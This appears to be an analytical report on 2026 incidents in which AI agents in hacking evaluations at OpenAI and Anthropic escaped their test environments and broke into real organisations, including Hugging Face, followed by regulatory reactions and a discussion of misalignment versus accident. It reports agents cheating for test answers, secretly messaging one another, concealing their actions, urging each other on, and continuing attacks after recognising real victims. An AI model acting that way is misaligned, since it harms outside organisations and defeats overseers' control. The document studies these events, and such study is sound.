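OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the company as saying that it prompted the models "to pursue advanced exploitation", without the safeguards it applies to released products. The test environment was supposed to isolate the models from the internet, but in July they got out, entered parts of OpenAI's research systems, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

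OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to cheating. The agents were looking for answers to their test problems, some of which may have been unsolvable. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but they found a way to exchange messages, divided up the work and began to adopt one another's goals.

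Some agents recognised that the group was attacking a real company and refused to take part, while others recognised it and carried on. One hesitated, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Most already had the right answer but wrongly believed they also needed to show a legitimate solution, so the extra effort did not improve their scores. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that some agents also tried to conceal their actions. An internal team had noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand what those findings meant.

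OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

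The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and kept going. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, where its plan would be wrong, but decided that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Newer models might behave better, but three unplanned incidents with different tasks are very weak evidence of a trend.

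Entrepreneur reports that Meta has disclosed similar incidents and that two members of the US Congress cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced a bill requiring AI companies to be able to shut down or slow their models.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and its requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents. On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*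 (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

### Misalignment, accident or careless instruction

These incidents were not misuse, because no user or developer wanted the victims harmed. They were accidents under Shah and colleagues' definitions if the models didn't know they were causing unwanted harm, and misalignment if the models did know.

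A careless instruction can lead to an honest mistake or to something worse. If a customer sends a locksmith to the wrong address and the locksmith opens the door, that is an honest mistake. If the locksmith then sees a stranger's family photographs in the hall and still opens the safe, the customer's error no longer fully explains what the locksmith did.

Anthropic's incidents began as honest mistakes. The company had told Claude to break into something, set no limits on where to look and given it false information about the internet connection. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the problem. The research model's run looks like an accident, because the model stopped when it understood the situation. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it was dealing with a real company, which is much closer to misalignment. Mythos 5 is harder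 to classify, because it noticed the evidence but explained it away.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, describes an operational failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later view fits the evidence better, since an open internet connection doesn't explain why a model would continue after recognising a real victim. Anthropic was also investigating an incident at the UK AI Security Institute that can't be explained by a mistaken belief that the model was offline, because Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

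The case for misalignment is strongest at OpenAI, which described the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' skill, but many agents cheated to get a passing grade, and some dropped their own tasks to help the group. Neither OpenAI nor any user had intended the agents to pursue those goals.

OpenAI's test setup clearly affected the models' behavior. OpenAI had told them to hack, removed safeguards and set tasks that might be impossible. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software of its public product. But if 1% of runs had gone wrong before, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 bad runs in every million. The setup also doesn't fully explain why the models had this tendency.

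Anthropic has some evidence about where this behaviour comes from. It trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Neither the same model without the extra training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Rewarding cheating in training can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but the experiment used a high concentration of flawed exercises and doesn't prove that the same thing caused the real incidents.

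None of the companies' accounts describes a model with a lasting aim of escaping human control. The agents were trying to finish a test. The worst of these incidents would fall in the middle of the Center for Strategic and International Studies scale, as strategic behaviour in pursuit of an assigned goal, but this time there were real victims.

### Models that can act on what they know

The argument for worrying mainly about misuse depended on models being unable to complete long tasks unaided. By July 2026, they could do so in computer intrusion. OpenAI's agents had chosen their own targets, found new flaws and broken into an outside company over several days without anyone directing them. Ten months earlier, Chinese spies using Claude had still needed to approve its main steps and check its claims.

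The agents worked under unusually favourable conditions, with no ordinary safeguards, an enormous amount of computing power and the ability to build on one another's discoveries. Anthropic's models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, so their success is weaker evidence of ability. The incidents also don't show that models can manage a laboratory or a café.

So far, deliberate intrusions seem to have done more damage than accidental ones. The most serious of Anthropic's accidental cases exposed several hundred rows of a company's data. The ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and published some of it to force a payment. Extortionists know the value of a stolen customer list, while the agents in the accidental cases were only looking for test answers.

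That extortionist can use the same abilities, and may need to give the model little more than a goal. This situation led Ngo to question the line between misuse and misalignment. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar ability soon.
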